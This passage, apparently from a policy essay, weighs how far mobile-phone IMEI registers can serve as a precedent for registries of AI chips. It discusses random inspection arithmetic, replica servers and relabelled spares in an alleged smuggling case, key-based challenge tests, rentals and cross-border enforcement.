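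Chip registers can also afford checks that no phone register could justify, such as examining individual devices on a bench. CNAS allowed $200 for each inspection, including shipping and staff time. That is 0.5% of the price of a $40,000 chip, but it would be a large part of the value of a second-hand phone.

Phone registers cannot show how such a check would fare against a government. IAPS distinguishes attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, and those who spend heavily and do not care if they are caught. Phone thieves and repair stalls mostly resemble the first two. An intelligence agency that wanted to extract keys from GPUs could belong to the third, and the history of phone registers includes no test against that kind of attacker.

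### Fifty-nine inspections

Random inspection needs neither a checkpoint nor a willing reporter, so it is the natural substitute for both. Suppose an agency has registered a large stock of chips and 5% of them are missing. By the same arithmetic that CNAS used, the chance that 59 random draws find at least one gap is:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

If 1% of the chips are missing, it takes 299 random draws to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one missing chip. If 5% are missing, 59 draws are enough, whether the stock is 100,000 chips or 10 million. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

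The calculation assumes that an inspector can tell when a chip is missing, but replica servers could hide its absence. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user. In the March 2026 indictment of Super Micro's co-founder, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent servers to China and put thousands of non-working replicas where the originals were supposed to be.

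The manufacturer audited a warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were later on display for a Commerce Department inspection. Beforehand, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they then attached to the replicas and their boxes. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

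The figure of 59 is badly wrong if inspectors accept a printed number. The next table assumes that 5% of the stock is missing and that the owner offers a substitute whenever the agency asks for a missing chip.

| Chance that the inspector recognises a substitute | Chance that 59 draws reveal a gap | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 10% | 26% | 598 |
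| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

An owner could use a few spare GPUs to cover for thousands of missing chips in an inspection by post. The agency names a serial number and gives the owner a day or two to send the chip. The owner could put that number on a spare of the same model, post it, and relabel it for the next request when it came back. The spares would pass a test of whether the hardware works.

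Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn inspectors to look for both swapped serial numbers and replicas. They suggest checking the serial number first, then confirming the result with a slower and more expensive test in which the powered-on chip signs a challenge.

For that second step, the registry would have to store each chip's certified public key with its serial number. A replica could not sign at all, and the relabelled spare would sign with its own key, which would not match the registered one. As long as nobody had extracted the missing chip's key, the inspector would recognise nearly every substitute, and 59 draws would again be enough.

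If the test runs on the owner's server, that server could secretly forward the challenge to the missing GPU in China. To guard against this, the inspector could time the reply or move the chip to a machine the owner has never controlled.

### Repairs and broken chips

If about 5% of A100s fail each year, as CNAS estimates, smugglers could pass off many missing chips as failures. Avellar and Grunewald cite a much lower figure from a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs a year.

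At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, a stock of 1 million chips would produce 4,500 failures annually, and 10,000 false reports would more than triple the total. At 5%, the same number of false reports would raise the total by only a fifth. The lower rate comes from one research centre, which may not be typical of commercial data centres, and some failed chips may stay in place. But if the lower rate is closer to the truth, false claims of breakage would be much easier to spot.

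Criminals obtained the tools that authorised repairers used to restore a phone's IMEI. A chip registry does not need such tools, because when a repair replaces the processor, the registry can retire the old key and record the new one.

Scrapped devices are also less of a problem for a chip register than for a phone register. In Colombia, the number of a discarded phone could stay on the permitted list, and a forger could copy it onto another phone. A dead processor cannot sign a challenge, so its entry is of little use to a forger. The greater risk is that someone reports a chip as dead and then repairs it, leaving a working GPU that inspectors do not expect to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

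### Chips sold before the registry

Nigeria could enrol phones already in use because its mobile networks detected them, but a chip registry would have no equivalent way to detect chips already in use. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system needed, and that governments might not even be able to find them.

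The proposed agreement on superintelligence would reconstruct the stock of existing chips from several years of sales records held by chip designers, server makers and distributors. This would be easier than for phones because AI chips have few sellers. But a sales record lists the first buyer, and the chips most worth finding have since changed hands. Their current holders would have to come forward, and an amnesty for them would have the same drawback as the phone amnesties, because it would admit smuggled chips to the register along with legally acquired ones.

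The gap left by older, unregistered chips should shrink as those chips become less competitive. Until then, a developer could declare a cluster of tracked chips that stays below a legal threshold and add enough unregistered ones to exceed it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that newer training methods can use a mixture of hardware.

### Countries that do not cooperate

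Chip exporters have more influence over their buyers than the GSMA has over mobile operators, because a data-centre company that ignores the rules can lose access to the next generation of GPUs. Most mobile operators do not take part in the GSMA's registry, and they can ignore its Block List and go on serving customers as before.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that American export rules continue to apply to goods after a foreign company has bought them, and that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign resellers. But tracking the chips may require company records and site visits abroad, which are impractical without the other government's agreement.

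Convergence Analysis found no American precedent for requiring two foreign organisations to report a transfer between them. The US government could try to impose this requirement by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and by threatening to cut off companies that refused. The group expected substantial resistance from allies worried about American surveillance.

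The phone precedent overstates how well a chip registry would work within China. A foreign operator that does not block stolen phones usually does not care where they came from. But the Chinese government wants its companies to have computing power and objects to US export controls, so it has no reason to let American inspectors look for smuggled GPUs. To be useful, the registry would have to work in the countries that chips pass through on the way to China.

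### Blocking a data centre by mistake

A chip registry that only keeps records cannot turn chips off. A false entry might lead to an investigation or delay the owner's next order, which is less immediate than losing phone service. False entries become more dangerous if the registry is connected to a lock that can disable the chips.

Nvidia's list of equipment that relies on its GPUs includes medical scanners, air-traffic radar, traffic-management systems, casino machines and games consoles, so it covers far more than the data-centre chips that a registry would track. But wrongly blocking a single data-centre GPU could still hold up thousands of others until staff replaced it. Shavit notes that the chips in a training run work in step, so pausing one can make all the others wait.

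Phone rules limit the harm from blocking by letting a blocked handset make emergency calls. IAPS mentions a comparable partial restriction for chips, which is to slow the connections between them until the owner explains the problem. That would hinder large-scale training but still let each chip do smaller jobs.

Chip owners should also find it easier than phone owners to prove that their device is the genuine one. A Colombian whose IMEI had been copied needed the original box or an invoice, neither of which was conclusive. If two companies claimed the same chip, each could try to answer a challenge, and only the one with the genuine processor would succeed. This quick test would be of little help, however, if nobody had the authority to act on the result, and a registry that copied the rules of GSMA's *Device Registry* would leave that authority with whoever made the false entry.

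### Rented chips

Identity and location checks do not reveal who is using a chip, and Chinese companies already remotely use some chips located in nearby countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*.

Mobile networks can partly solve this problem because they identify the SIM as well as the handset. A registry of chips and owners has no second identifier like the SIM. The equivalent would presumably be the cloud provider's customer account, and the registry would need both that account and the chip's record to identify who was using a chip.

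*OHGOOD* proposes that providers report rentals within about seven days of their start. Some customers rent by the hour, so their work could be finished before the report arrived. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much capacity cloud providers supply to each customer, and they rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively intrusive. As with SIM cards, the person who opened a cloud account may be acting for somebody else.

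### The case against the precedent and the case for it

Critics of the phone comparison can argue that phone registers work because victims supply the information, the network checks each phone repeatedly, and blocking takes effect without a visit to the owner. None of these conditions holds for chip smuggling, so India's success in tracing about 62% of its blocked phones does not indicate how many smuggled GPUs a registry would find.

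On this view, nuclear safeguards are a better model than phone registers, because nuclear inspectors deal with governments that may be hiding something. Shavit, who also uses the nuclear comparison, estimated that catching one training run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. About 232 inspectors could do the work, compared with the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Nuclear inspectors, unlike the operators of phone registers, have had to look for hidden facilities, and they have failed in the way that should most worry the operators of a chip registry. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the agency relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

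Unlike nuclear material, phones and GPUs pass through thousands of resellers, come back from repair with different parts, and lose most of their appeal when a new model comes out. This ordinary trade caused many of the phone registers' failures, through copied labels, leaked repair tools, dealers' faulty records and devices sold before the rules began. None of those problems depends on a mobile network, so the evidence is still relevant to AI chips even though they don't use one.

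The history of phone registers also gives a fair idea of how chip smugglers will respond to new controls. Colombia's regulator found that criminals adapted to each new control, and British thieves changed the IMEI, the only number that the networks read. If the American indictment is accurate, chip smugglers moved the stickers on their goods after working out that inspectors were reading them.

A false identifier is harder to correct on a chip than on a phone. A mobile operator can check a phone every time it connects, and may notice a copied IMEI months after first accepting it. CNAS's programme would inspect about one chip in 2,000 each year, so any given chip would have roughly a 0.25% chance of being inspected over five years. An inspector who accepts a false label will therefore probably never see that chip again.
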